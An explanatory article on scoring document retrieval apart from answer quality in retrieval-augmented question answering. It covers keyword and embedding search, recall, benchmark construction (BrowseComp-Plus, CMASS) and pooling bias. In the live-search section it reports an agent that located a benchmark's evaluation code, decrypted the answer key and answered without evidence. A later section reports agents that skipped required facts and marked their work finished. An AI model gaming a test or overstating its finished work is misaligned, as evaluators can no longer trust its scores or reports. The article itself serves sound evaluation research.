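# Scoring document retrieval separately from answers in question-answering systems

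## Why retrieval and answering are scored apart

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents from a large collection and a language model uses them to write an answer. Developers use RAG because a language model's training data does not include a company's contracts or yesterday's news, and the model will often produce a fluent answer even when it lacks the information. Either the search or the writing can fail while the other works, so evaluators score retrieval on its own as well as the final answer.

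*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) builds hard questions by linking simple ones, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Answering this question takes three facts, each from a different document: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. These are the question's required facts (papers also call them nuggets, hops or subtopics). A document that supports at least one of them is an evidence document. The gold document is the one that contains the final answer, here the passage on Northern Ireland's currency.

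### The parts of the system

The corpus is the fixed collection of documents that the system searches. Documents are often too long to handle whole, so developers cut them into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a hundred to a few hundred words. They do this before anyone asks a question, and a bad cut can separate a date from the name it belongs to. The retriever takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents or passages. The generator, called the reader in older papers, is the language model that receives the question and the top of that list and writes the answer.

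BM25, the standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. A shared word counts for more if few passages in the corpus contain it, so "Giles" outweighs "died", and "where" adds almost nothing. Each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula lowers the scores of long passages, which would otherwise match more words just because they are long. In their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) say BM25 is often the safer choice for names, identifiers and code. It handles paraphrase poorly, so a passage that mentions only a country's "legal tender" gets no credit for the query word "currency". On the Giles question, BM25 should easily find the passage about his death, but the passage that places Belfast in Northern Ireland may share no informative words with the question.

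Embedding search, or dense retrieval, ranks passages by similarity of meaning. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to bring a question's vector closer to the vectors of passages that answer it. The system computes the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it converts only the question and ranks passages by how closely their vectors line up with the question's. With this method, "legal tender" and "currency" have similar vectors. However, a single vector has to represent the whole passage for every question, so it loses fine distinctions. The Belfast passage remains a problem for dense retrieval too. Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), who reuse MuSiQue's questions in *ConRAG*, warn that retrievers can miss documents in the middle of a chain because they resemble the query only weakly.

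Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings. Some add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the top of the list. In *MSRS*, Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rerank BM25's top 20 results on a collection of story chapters. Reranking raised the share of a question's relevant chapters found in the first eight results from 23.2% to 30.1%, while a good embedding model reached 51.2% without a reranker. Reranking also can't recover relevant passages that fall outside the top 20.

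A search agent replaces the single pass with a loop in which a language model writes queries, reads the results and searches again before it answers. On the Giles question, an agent can look up where he died, read "Belfast", and then search for Belfast. Each passage is easy to find once the query names the right place. Agents differ in how much they search. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several agents 830 deliberately obscure questions over a fixed corpus of about 100,000 web documents. GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question, while the open model Qwen3-32B averaged about one search.

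### Four kinds of question that need several documents

The effect of a missing document depends on the type of question. The Giles question is a chain of linked facts, where each step depends on the answer to the one before. Such questions are usually called multi-hop, and *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) defines multi-hop retrieval as the search for such a chain. Most chains are short. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2025), Krishna, Krishna and colleagues had people write 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, and about 71% need only two or three. If one link is missing, the system has to guess it, and every later step depends on that guess.

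A list question asks for every item that meets a condition, such as "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" The example comes from *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022), whose questions have 13 answers on average, each with one or two evidence passages. The passages do not depend on one another, so if the retriever misses two players, the answer loses those two names but keeps the rest. If 13 players are in 13 separate passages and the generator receives only five, at least eight players will be missing however well the retriever ranks the passages.

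Counts and totals need the same complete list but show the user only a number. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" of a corpus of research papers. If the system misses a paper and answers eleven instead of twelve, the answer is wrong, and the user can't tell from it that a paper is missing. Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed-length result list leads to systematic undercounting, because there are often more relevant mentions than the list can hold. Ordinary business questions can also require counting, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gives the example "How many contracts expire this quarter?" These questions are also harder for the generator. With 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, the best model in that paper scored 92.3%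 on single-document questions and 75.5% on aggregation questions.

A report has to cover many aspects of a subject, and no single version of it is the right answer. One collection that Phanse and colleagues use holds 137 meetings about the design of a remote control. Buttons come up in 131 of them, but coloured buttons in only three. A summary of what the team said about coloured buttons needs those three, yet nearly every other meeting looks relevant because it mentions buttons. Scores for reports therefore measure coverage. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), which describes one strand of a long-running evaluation campaign, one system's reports covered 84% of the sub-topics and another's covered 36%.

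Anyone judging an evaluation should check that its questions need several documents, because a question can combine several facts from a single document. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) generated an exam with multi-step question types modelled on well-known multi-hop datasets, but on one corpus, 98 of the 100 final questions had all their evidence in a single document.

### Four outcomes, one score

For any question, the retriever either found all the evidence or did not, and the answer is either right or wrong. *Agentic AutoRAG* counts retrieval as successful only if the retrieved passages contain every piece of evidence the question depends on. An answer score does not distinguish questions where retrieval succeeded from those where it failed.

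| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence found | The system worked, though the model might have answered correctly without any documents. | The generator had what it needed and failed. The answer score makes this look the same as a failed search. |
| Some evidence missing | Memory, a guess or a shortcut filled the gap. The answer score counts a full success. | The search failed. Whether the generator could have used the evidence remains unknown. |

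Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved text lacks the necessary evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer each question. When it did not, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Some of the questions they got right had yes-or-no answers, and for others the model supplied a missing link from memory. On the Giles question, a generator given the passages on his death and on Northern Ireland's currency, but not the one on Belfast, would almost certainly fill the gap from memory and answer pound sterling.

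A model can sometimes answer a whole question from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 worked closed-book, with no documents or search, and solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, the set of web-search puzzles from which BrowseComp-Plus derives. A puzzle counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. On 335 new questions about facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%. Evaluators sometimes choose a generator because it can answer fewer questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two candidates on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek answered 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B 18.58%. The study used Qwen3-32B because its correct answers were more likely to reflect the retrieved evidence.

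Evaluations should check for guessing separately. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026) had six models answer every question without seeing any documents. It separated yes-or-no and two-option questions, where random guessing is right 50% of the time, from questions that required recalling a specific fact.

Shortcuts are subtler, since the model may use the documents and still skip most of the reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues describe a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. It seems to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut first, but the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer using the last step alone. They show that such shortcuts matter more in longer chains. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *k* steps with probability at most *p^k*, which is about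 0.73 for *p* = 0.9 and three steps. A model that jumps to the last step succeeds with some probability *r* that does not shrink as the chain grows. Trivedi and colleagues filtered their questions to push *r* below *p^k*, so that reasoning through every step would succeed more often than the shortcut.

A system can also retrieve the right evidence and still answer wrongly. *LiveBrowseComp* found that after a search returned a document supporting the answer, no model used that evidence in its next three rounds more than about a third of the time. Better retrieval would not have helped much there. Krishna and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, every Wikipedia article it needed, and it still missed 27% of the questions. About 80% of the misses involved calculation, tables or a final conversion step. Some errors of this kind are not the generator's fault. Joren and colleagues found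 cases where the reference answer contradicted the source document.

The answer score is least informative about the generator when the evidence is missing and the answer is wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 14.58% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when it searched with BM25, but 93.49% in Chen and colleagues' supplied-evidence condition, where it received all the labelled evidence and did no searching.

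Bad retrieval can also make answers worse than no retrieval at all. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this by deleting every evidence document from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, leaving only irrelevant documents and hard negatives, which resemble the evidence but do not support the answer. Six models averaged 26.1% with no search and 6.2% when they searched this stripped corpus. Few real searches fail so completely, so the drop is probably near the upper end of what bad retrieval causes in practice.

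### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the evidence documents that the retriever found, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are evidence. If a retriever returns five passages for the Giles question, and the only evidence among them is the passage on his death and the one on Northern Ireland's currency, recall is two out of three and precision is two out of five. A list of 20 may also include the Belfast passage, which would raise recall to three out of three but lower precision to three out of 20. Because recall depends on the length of the list, evaluators report it "at k", for the first *k* results.

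For question answering, recall usually deserves more attention than precision. A generator can ignore a useless passage, but if a passage it needs is missing, it has to rely on memory or guess. Precision still matters because extra text takes up space and, as Tang and colleagues note, models use long contexts less well. High recall is also hard to achieve on current questions. BrowseComp-Plus has an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question. With the full question as the query, BM25 found 1.2% of these documents in its first five results, and the best embedding model that Chen and colleagues tested found 14.5%.

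### Where the method comes from

Calculating both numbers requires a record of which documents are relevant to which question. This practice goes back to the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing scientific papers at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. His group's final collection had 1,400 documents, 225 requests and a record of which documents were relevant to each request. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, lecture slides from the US standards institute NIST, describes the Cranfield tradition as using fixed documents, fixed queries and relevance judgments. According to Voorhees, such laboratory tests cost less than studies with users and give more diagnostic information, though they are necessarily an abstraction.

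Research groups had shared test collections, but their results still weren't comparable because they continued to use different data and measures. NIST began the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to fix this by giving every participant the same documents and questions. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2002) identifies TREC and its counterparts CLEF and NTCIR as the modern form of the Cranfield design. That design has had fierce critics from the start, and a good ranking does not guarantee that a person or a generator will get what they need from it.

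Cranfield-style tests treat relevance as similarity of topic, which fits question answering badly. TREC's assessors counted a document as relevant if they would use anything in it for a report on the topic. The answer here depends on the Belfast passage, but that passage is about neither Billy Giles nor money, so an assessor who had not worked out the chain could reasonably reject it. Chen and colleagues kept the Cranfield design for BrowseComp-Plus but changed what a relevance label means. OpenAI's o3 model split each question into clues and proposed web pages as evidence for them. Human annotators then marked the text that supports each clue, and they revised the clues or searched for more documents where the model's evidence fell short.

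## Building a fixed corpus with labelled evidence

Relevance labels are useful only if the labelled documents stay available and every retriever under test searches the same collection. Many evaluations of search agents have no labels and use a commercial web search service. This is cheap and realistic, and it lets evaluators compare whole systems, but they can't determine how much of a score is due to the retriever.

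### Why live web search cannot isolate the retriever

Web pages change fast enough to move scores within weeks. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks each claim an agent submits against the live version of the page the agent cites. Its developers judged one fixed set of agent outputs three times, and the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Judging noise is too small to explain the drop, because five repeated judgings of another fixed run differed by less than one point.

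Search results also change over time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) ran web searches for the same 2,000 questions twice, about three months apart, and compared the top three links. Overlap was the number of links in both lists divided by the number of distinct links across the two, so two lists of three that share two links score 0.5. The average was 0.47 for the trivia questions of TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, whose questions need two Wikipedia articles. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found 45% overlap between runs of ordinary web search at different times, and 18% for Google's AI Overviews.

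The ranking method is also hidden. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) ran its agents on Tavily, a hosted search service that does not publish its index, its ranking model or its rules for refreshing pages. If an agent scores higher in June than in March, the agent, the index or the ranking may have changed. Researchers also can't isolate the retriever's effect by changing the ranking method while keeping the documents the same. A fixed corpus makes this easy. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding model on a fixed corpus, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

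Live search can even lead an agent to the answer key. *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus found BrowseComp's evaluation code, rebuilt its decryption scheme and recovered the answers from an online copy of the dataset. An answer obtained that way counts as correct even though the agent found no evidence for it.

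Comparisons between systems are more stable than their scores. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) ran retrieval systems on snapshots of a web collection from March, May and August 2023. The systems' March scores correlated at 0.954 with their May scores and 0.965 with their August scores. The agents in *EverydayBench* also kept their order from run to run. A team that only wants to know which complete agent is better can therefore use live search if it runs all the agents within a short period and saves the raw search results, as *When Search Agents Should Ask* advises. But the saved results cover only the queries those agents wrote, so a new agent that words a query differently has no saved results to replay.

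### From 1,266 questions to 830

BrowseComp-Plus, which appeared in August 2025 and at the ACL conference in 2026, replaces live search with a fixed corpus. Chen and colleagues began with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which had short answers but no supporting documents. The questions are deliberately written without naming their subject. One describes a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making".

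Searching forward from such a question is slow, so the team gave o3, which proposed the evidence, the answer along with the question. For 124 questions, o3 produced nothing usable because it broke the output format or declined to answer. The team then tried to download every page o3 had cited, but o3 had made up some of the URLs and some pages could not be scraped. A question might be unanswerable without all its pages, so the team dropped the 137 questions with at least one page missing, which left 1,005.

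Fourteen university students checked these questions, spending more than 400 hours, or roughly 24 minutes per question. They had to mark the exact words that justified each clue, which kept them from approving a page just because it looked right. They also decided whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents, and searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. The team checked ten questions from each student and found over 80% agreement.

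The students passed 830 questions and rejected 175. Of the rejected questions, 42 needed distances from Google Maps, which documents rarely state for arbitrary pairs of places. Another 13 had ambiguous answers or several valid ones. The most common reason for rejection was that nobody could find enough evidence in a reasonable time. A few questions were wrong, including one that treated an author and an actor with the same name as a single person.

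Some faults remained after this process. *FineVerify* (2026), which describes a method for checking answers clue by clue, reports 10 faulty questions in a subset of 200, each confirmed by two reviewers. The real number is probably a little higher, since the count leaves out any faults the method missed.

Static copies of pages also limit what a corpus can contain. For example, an OECD page on mammography machines shows different figures when a reader operates a control, but its web address stays the same. A scraper that saves the page in its initial state misses those figures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus does not capture interactive pages well.

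### Evidence documents, gold documents and hard negatives

The students recorded two kinds of label, evidence and gold. An average question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are also gold documents. For the bread question, the page with the paper's abstract is a gold document because it contains the title. The staff pages that show the West Bengal post and the PhD are evidence documents only.

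Chen and colleagues defined gold documents by meaning instead of by matching text. If a question asks how many publications an author has and the answer is seven, the author's publication list is a gold document even if the numeral never appears on it. Automatic matching would miss that page and would accept a page that contained a seven for some other reason.

Recall over the evidence documents measures whether a system found support for all the clues, while recall over the gold documents measures only whether it found the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the evidence set to track what agents retrieve. It uses the gold set to decide whether a wrong answer counts as a failure to use what the agent had found, because it treats a gold document as sufficient to derive the answer.

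That goes further than the students' instructions to mark documents that contain the answer. The abstract of the bread paper does not list its authors' workplaces or degrees. An agent that retrieved only the abstract would have little reason to prefer it to another paper about bread, so this method may count some agents as having ignored evidence they never had.

A corpus of evidence documents alone would be far too easy to search, so the team added hard negatives. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler queries, and a Google search service returned up to 100 results for each. After scraping and removing duplicates, the team had an average of 76 negatives per question and a corpus of 100,195 documents. Nobody read the negatives, so a page that happens to support a clue still counts as irrelevant (see the next section).

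The choice of o3 also affects the labels, because pages that its searches find easily are more likely to become evidence. Chen and colleagues list this as a possible bias, although the students replaced many of the pages.

### Moving questions onto an independent corpus

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, including two of BrowseComp-Plus's creators, later criticised its corpus because both the evidence and the distractors were chosen question by question. They think this makes the task more like a controlled exercise in document selection than a search. They moved the questions to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. They added no documents to support the questions, so they kept a question only if ClimbMix already stated the facts behind it.

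Their first release covers only BrowseComp-Plus questions. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 received each question with its answer and original evidence documents, and split the question into separate facts, usually five to eight. One question asks for the by-name of a village whose volunteers found and dated a lost bridge. The agent had to establish that a heritage society found the bridge near Ancrum in 2018, that Ancrum takes its name from a river and a walking stick, and that its old by-name is "Little Lovely". These are required facts, because without any one of them the question would be ambiguous or unanswerable. The question also says that the bridge is very old, which the paper calls a confirmatory fact because removing it changes neither the answer nor its uniqueness.

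The agent then grounded each fact by searching ClimbMix with BM25 and attaching the documents that state it. The original documents served only as hints, not as evidence. Of the 830 questions, 326 could still be answered from what the agent found. The team kept only the 65 that had a document for every fact, including the confirmatory ones. One dropped question had the film *12th Fail* as its answer. Documents in ClimbMix confirmed the film's release date, director and plot, but none gave the birth year of the author whose book it adapts.

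A second agent then answered every remaining question from the attached documents alone. This test is weaker than it appears because GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model in the same family, can answer 70.2% of the final questions without the documents. After reading the questions, the authors still removed eight that had passed every automatic check, leaving 57. For one of the eight, the documents showed that a writer ran a diagnostic clinic but not that she held the post in May 2017, which the question required.

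The automatic steps needed supervision because the agents skipped facts they considered unnecessary and marked questions as finished. They also searched documents for keywords instead of reading them, and sometimes treated a passing mention as support.

### The audit for CMASS

In October 2026 the project released CMASS, which has 423 questions from four benchmarks. Of these, 80 come from BrowseComp-Plus, 204 from HotpotQA, 71 from DeepSearchQA and 68 from TRQA. The DeepSearchQA questions ask for sets of answers, and the TRQA questions ask for counts and other totals. The team checked whether each question had a unique and complete answer, and an author reviewed every question and answer. Where possible, the team repaired faulty questions instead of discarding them.

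Even some simple questions lacked a unique answer. One HotpotQA question asks which award the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle won. The expected answer is the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards, so the team limited the question to the period after 1942 and before 1948, which only the Nobel Prize fits. The team excluded a question about how many times Margaret Atwood has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize because the stored answer was five and ClimbMix records a later shortlisting in 2019.

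Completeness mattered most for lists and counts. The reference answer to a question about NBA draftees who averaged over 15 points "in a season" left out Sasha Vezenkov, who did so in the EuroLeague. The team specified an NBA season, which made the original list correct. Another question asked for the number of Louisa May Alcott's siblings. The source listed only sisters, but ClimbMix also records a brother who lived for two days, so the team changed "siblings" to "sisters" and kept the answer of two.

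BM25 searches produced 48,158 pairs of a question and a candidate document. Earlier steps had already confirmed 3,570 of these as evidence, and language-model judges labelled the other 44,588. A second judge rechecked 20,064 of those, and about 9% of the rechecked pairs needed a further ruling. Including duplicates and some documents that test agents had found, the final set has 40,736 relevant pairs.

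Duplicates matter in any large web corpus because a retriever that returns a copy of an evidence document deserves the same credit as one that returns the original. Nearly 40% of ClimbMix's documents have at least one exact or near copy, and 3,424 documents consist of the single word "Cats". The team represented each document as the set of its five-word sequences and counted two documents as near-duplicates if their sets scored at least 0.7 on the overlap measure used above for search links.

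Comparing every pair of 553 million documents is impractical, so a hashing method called MinHash first picks out likely near copies. It gives each document 73 codes of seven hash values each. For two documents with overlap *J*, each hash value matches with probability *J*, so a code matches with probability *J*^7. The chance that at least one code matches is 1 − (1 − *J*^7)^73. At *J* = 0.7 this is 99.81%, so the method misses few pairs with at least that much overlap. Near copies received a label only if they repeated the supporting evidence. These copies make up 6.7% of the final labels.

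### Evidence that rules candidates out

Most evidence shows that something meets a question's conditions, but lists and counts also depend on evidence that something fails them. One TRQA question asks how many US states have a geographic centre south of New Jersey's and a lowest point at the Atlantic Ocean or in "Mississippi County". The stored answer was eight. Kentucky's lowest point is on the Mississippi River but in Fulton County, so it fails the condition and the correct count is seven. A system that never finds Kentucky's lowest point has no sound basis for excluding the state.

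Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore label evidence as inclusion evidence, which shows that a candidate belongs, or exclusion evidence, which shows that it does not. About 35% of the facts they retained for set and aggregate questions are exclusion evidence. A benchmark that labels only inclusion evidence would treat the documents containing those facts as irrelevant. An agent that checked Kentucky and correctly rejected it would lose precision and gain no recall.

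Exclusion evidence is harder to collect because documents rarely state that something fails a condition. The evaluator has to find a different value, such as Fulton County, and work out that it conflicts with the question. Sometimes the corpus contains no relevant value. A DeepSearchQA question asks which months between 2020 and 2023 meet a condition on petrol prices, but the price table in ClimbMix stops in April 2023. The table was not enough to confirm two of the months in the stored answer or rule out the later months missing from that answer, so the team shortened the period to 2020–2022.

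An evaluator also has to decide which candidates are plausible enough to need ruling out, because nobody can label a reason for excluding every possible candidate. The question about states has at most 50 candidates, but for a question about research papers or companies, the choice of near misses will affect the recall score.

### Built for the questions or found

| Benchmark | Documents in the corpus | Origin of the documents | Questions | Labelled documents per question |
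|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | Collected for the questions | 830 | 6.1 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | About 6.1 million | English Wikipedia | 232 | 1.7 |
| CMASS | About 553 million | Gathered to train language models | 423 | 96 |

Building a corpus around the questions means fewer of them have to be dropped, and the corpus takes little compute to search. In *RIVO*, Li, Huang and Yu (2026) built a small corpus of this kind for training agents, because searching a large collection repeatedly takes a lot of compute. The drawback is that every document is there because of some question. In a collection of 100,000 pages, the few dozen about bread probably all came from searches for one question, so a retriever that finds the topic has already narrowed the search to those pages. Chen and colleagues tested this objection by adding millions of web documents, and the ranking of their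 retrievers did not change.

Some designs fall in between. OpenResearcher, a project for training search agents, adds the evidence for its questions to about 15 million ordinary web documents, which serve as natural distractors. BrowseComp-Wikipedia uses BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone. *CORE* (2026), which tested an agent on this benchmark, reports 388 labelled pairs for its 232 questions. The benchmark has so few labels partly because it requires support for the answer but not for every clue.

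An independent corpus gives the most realistic search but needs the most storage and computing. ClimbMix's keyword index takes up 559 GB, which a university group can manage. Embedding search would need about 2.3 TB before any indexing, at one vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers per document, and a model would first have to process all 400 billion tokens. The first release therefore offered only BM25 keyword search.

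Scores on the two kinds of corpus are also hard to compare. On the same 57 questions, the best agent's evidence recall was 84.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and 21.4% on ClimbMix, but recall on ClimbMix is measured against more than 100 labelled documents per question, many of which state the same fact.

### Labels for documents, passages or facts

Document labels take the least work to make and are the easiest to reuse, but they work badly when documents are long. BrowseComp-Plus documents average 5,179 words, and Chen and colleagues showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in that opening part, so an agent could get full credit for retrieving a gold document without seeing the answer.

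Passage labels avoid this, but they tie the evaluation to one way of dividing the documents. If a developer changes the passage length, the old labels no longer match. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, labels locations that don't depend on how the documents are divided. Each question has the identifiers of the relevant papers, and each piece of evidence has a page number, with a table or figure number where there is one. The scoring then distinguishes a system that missed the paper from one that found the paper but missed the table. An evaluator working with contracts or manuals could do the same with section numbers.

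Fact labels record which required facts each document supports. They matter more as the corpus grows, because some facts are common and others rare. Of the 347 facts in the first ClimbMix release, 40 had at most two supporting documents, while about a quarter had more than 40. A document that supports a rare fact adds far more to the answer than another document repeating a common one, but a plain list of relevant documents gives them equal weight.

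Fact labels require someone to split every question consistently and check each document against each fact. Publishing the labels also lets developers tune their systems to them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish the question-level labels for CMASS but keep the fact labels private. Researchers can send in their retrieval logs, and the team returns fact-level scores.

### Real questions and generated ones

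BrowseComp's questions are far from what people normally type into a search box, because the question writers started with obscure facts and worked backwards to puzzles. The questions are useful for finding the limits of search agents, but much less useful for predicting how a company's help desk will perform.

The best source of questions is usually a log of what users have asked. Where no log exists, evaluators often have a language model write the questions. For example, *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which tests retrieval from medical guidelines on maternal and newborn health, sampled 4,540 passages. A model kept a passage only if a clinician could answer a specific question from it alone, and then wrote that question. It kept 3,185 passages, about 70%, and rejected text such as learning objectives and fragments of contents pages. Each question comes with one passage known to be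 relevant. This method is quick, but a single passage can answer each question, so it can't test whether a system finds evidence scattered across several passages.

Generated questions also differ from real ones in ways that affect some retrievers more than others. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students submitted about the same university faculty. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53 sources, while the generated ones averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165. Keyword search helped with the generated questions, which contain more words to match, but not with the students' questions. A developer who relied on the generated set would have added a slower component that didn't benefit users.

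Generated questions can still give an informative ranking of systems. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) varied how many passages a system retrieved and compared the resulting rankings on human and generated questions from four datasets. The rankings agreed moderately to strongly, though every system did worse on the human questions. Generated questions are therefore reasonable for choosing between settings of one retriever, but they are a poor basis for promising a particular level of performance. Kucia's result is also a reason for caution when using them to compare keyword search with embedding search.

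### What filtering does to difficulty

Discarding questions changes what a benchmark measures. BrowseComp-Plus dropped the questions for which neither o3 nor a student could find the evidence. These were probably among the hardest to search for, so the remaining 830 questions are likely to be somewhat easier than the original 1,266.

The ClimbMix filter had a similar but more visible effect. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 46.1% of all 830 questions closed-book, but 70.2% of the 57 that passed the filter. The difference is about four standard errors for a sample of that size, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 57 questions were not simpler, since they require about as many facts as the other answerable questions. A more likely reason is that facts found in an independent web collection are also more likely to be in a model's training data. Requiring complete evidence therefore left a set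 of questions on which a correct answer is weaker evidence that the search worked.

Other benchmarks do the opposite and remove questions that models can answer without searching, which suits an evaluation of retrieval. Liu and colleagues had three models attempt each question closed-book and kept the questions that at most one model answered correctly. This filter becomes less effective as models learn more. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 20 percentage points more a year later.

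*LoHoSearch* (2026) goes further and drops questions that a search agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 answers correctly several times. This makes the set harder, especially for DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the questions are filtered by that agent's results, its score on the finished set will understate its ability compared with a model that fails on different questions. Similarly, if an evaluator uses BM25 to remove easy questions, the results will understate BM25's performance relative to an embedding model.

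Filtering for difficulty also concentrates errors, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks very hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty and a system correctly answers half of the sound ones. Removing the questions it answers correctly leaves 475 sound questions and the same 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 9.5%. *LoHoSearch* guards against this by checking for alternative answers before the difficulty filter and having people review the remaining questions.

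Cleaning a question set can make it easier, as happened when *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed ambiguous and wrongly labelled items from a set of short factual questions. The paper then dropped another 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, leaving 1,000. An evaluator who drops easy questions should keep them and report scores on them too, since users will still ask them.

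## Relevant documents that nobody labelled

Calculating recall requires knowing how many evidence documents exist. To find out, someone has to check every document in the corpus against every question, which Cleverdon's group could do with its small collection at Cranfield. At 30 seconds a document, one person working without a break would need over 500 years to check ClimbMix's 553 million documents for a single question.

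Evaluators measure recall against the relevant documents they have labelled, and usually score an unjudged document, one that nobody has labelled for the question, as irrelevant. As a result, two retrievers with the same true recall can get different scores. Suppose 60 relevant documents exist and the labels cover 50 of them. A retriever that finds 40 of the labelled relevant documents and none of the unlabelled ones scores 40 out of 50, or 80%. Another finds 30 of the labelled ones and all 10 unlabelled ones, and scores 60%. Both found 40 of the 60, so their true recall is 67%.

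### Pooling

Most large test collections get their labels through pooling, which goes back to a 1975 report by Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen. The organisers run each question through several systems and take the top results from each, often the first 100. They merge these lists, remove duplicates and give the pool to human assessors, who mark each document as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

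*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a TREC collection of about a million news stories called AQUAINT. The pool for each question combined the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs (a run is one system's results for all the questions). The runs overlapped so much that the average pool held 756 documents, out of a possible 2,750.

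Pooling works because reasonable systems put many of the relevant documents near the top of their rankings. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined the TREC results and concluded that comparisons between systems looked reliable but recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool. The gaps were largest for questions with many relevant documents. In its slides, NIST interprets this work reassuringly, saying that the missed documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, so systems outside the pool were not harmed.

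### Leaving one system out

Zobel tested for that harm by scoring each run in the pool twice, first with the full labels and then without the relevant documents that only that run contributed. The drop in score estimates how much a system outside the pool would lose. Later versions of the test remove the documents that only one research group contributed, because a group's runs tend to resemble each other. On three of TREC's main collections from the 1990s, the average change was between 0.5% and 2.2%, about as much as a change of assessors can cause. On two cross-language collections, it was 6.3% and 8.0%.

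On AQUAINT the average was also small, at 3.2%, but one run lost nearly a quarter of its score. Its developers had built their queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same questions in an older collection, so they did not depend on the wording of the questions. The run was only slightly better than the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pools were relevant and had been contributed by no other run.

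Buckley and colleagues traced this to the words in the questions' titles. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the documents labelled relevant in AQUAINT, compared with 59% for the same questions in the older, smaller collection. Larger collections have more documents that contain the title words. Most systems rank those documents first, so the pool fills up before relevant documents with other wording can enter.

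Leaving one system out cannot reveal a bias that all the systems share. Scores on TREC's 2005 collection of 25 million web pages changed by only 3.9% on average in this test. But nearly all its runs were searches on title words, and a title word appeared in 90% of the documents labelled relevant. Buckley and colleagues consider such a collection suitable for comparing title-word searches but risky for other uses.

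The same worry applies to current benchmarks whose labels come from keyword search. For *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) found most of their candidate documents with BM25, and the three agents they evaluated also used it to search. The agents' pooled results contained 41,312 pairs of a question and a document that nobody had judged. To limit the work, the researchers had a language model write phrase rules for each required fact, such as a name together with a date, and the judges read only the 4,403 pairs that matched a rule. Of these, 3,102 (70%) supported a required fact. With duplicates, this added 3,456 labels, increasing the benchmark's total by about 9%.

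The other 36,909 pairs still count as irrelevant, though some are probably relevant, because the rules favour documents worded like the known evidence. Embedding retrievers are good at finding paraphrases, so they could lose credit for those documents. For 2,956 of the 3,456 additions, only one of the three agents had retrieved the document, so a fourth agent would probably find many more relevant documents that nobody has judged. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that their pool favours the three agents over new retrievers.

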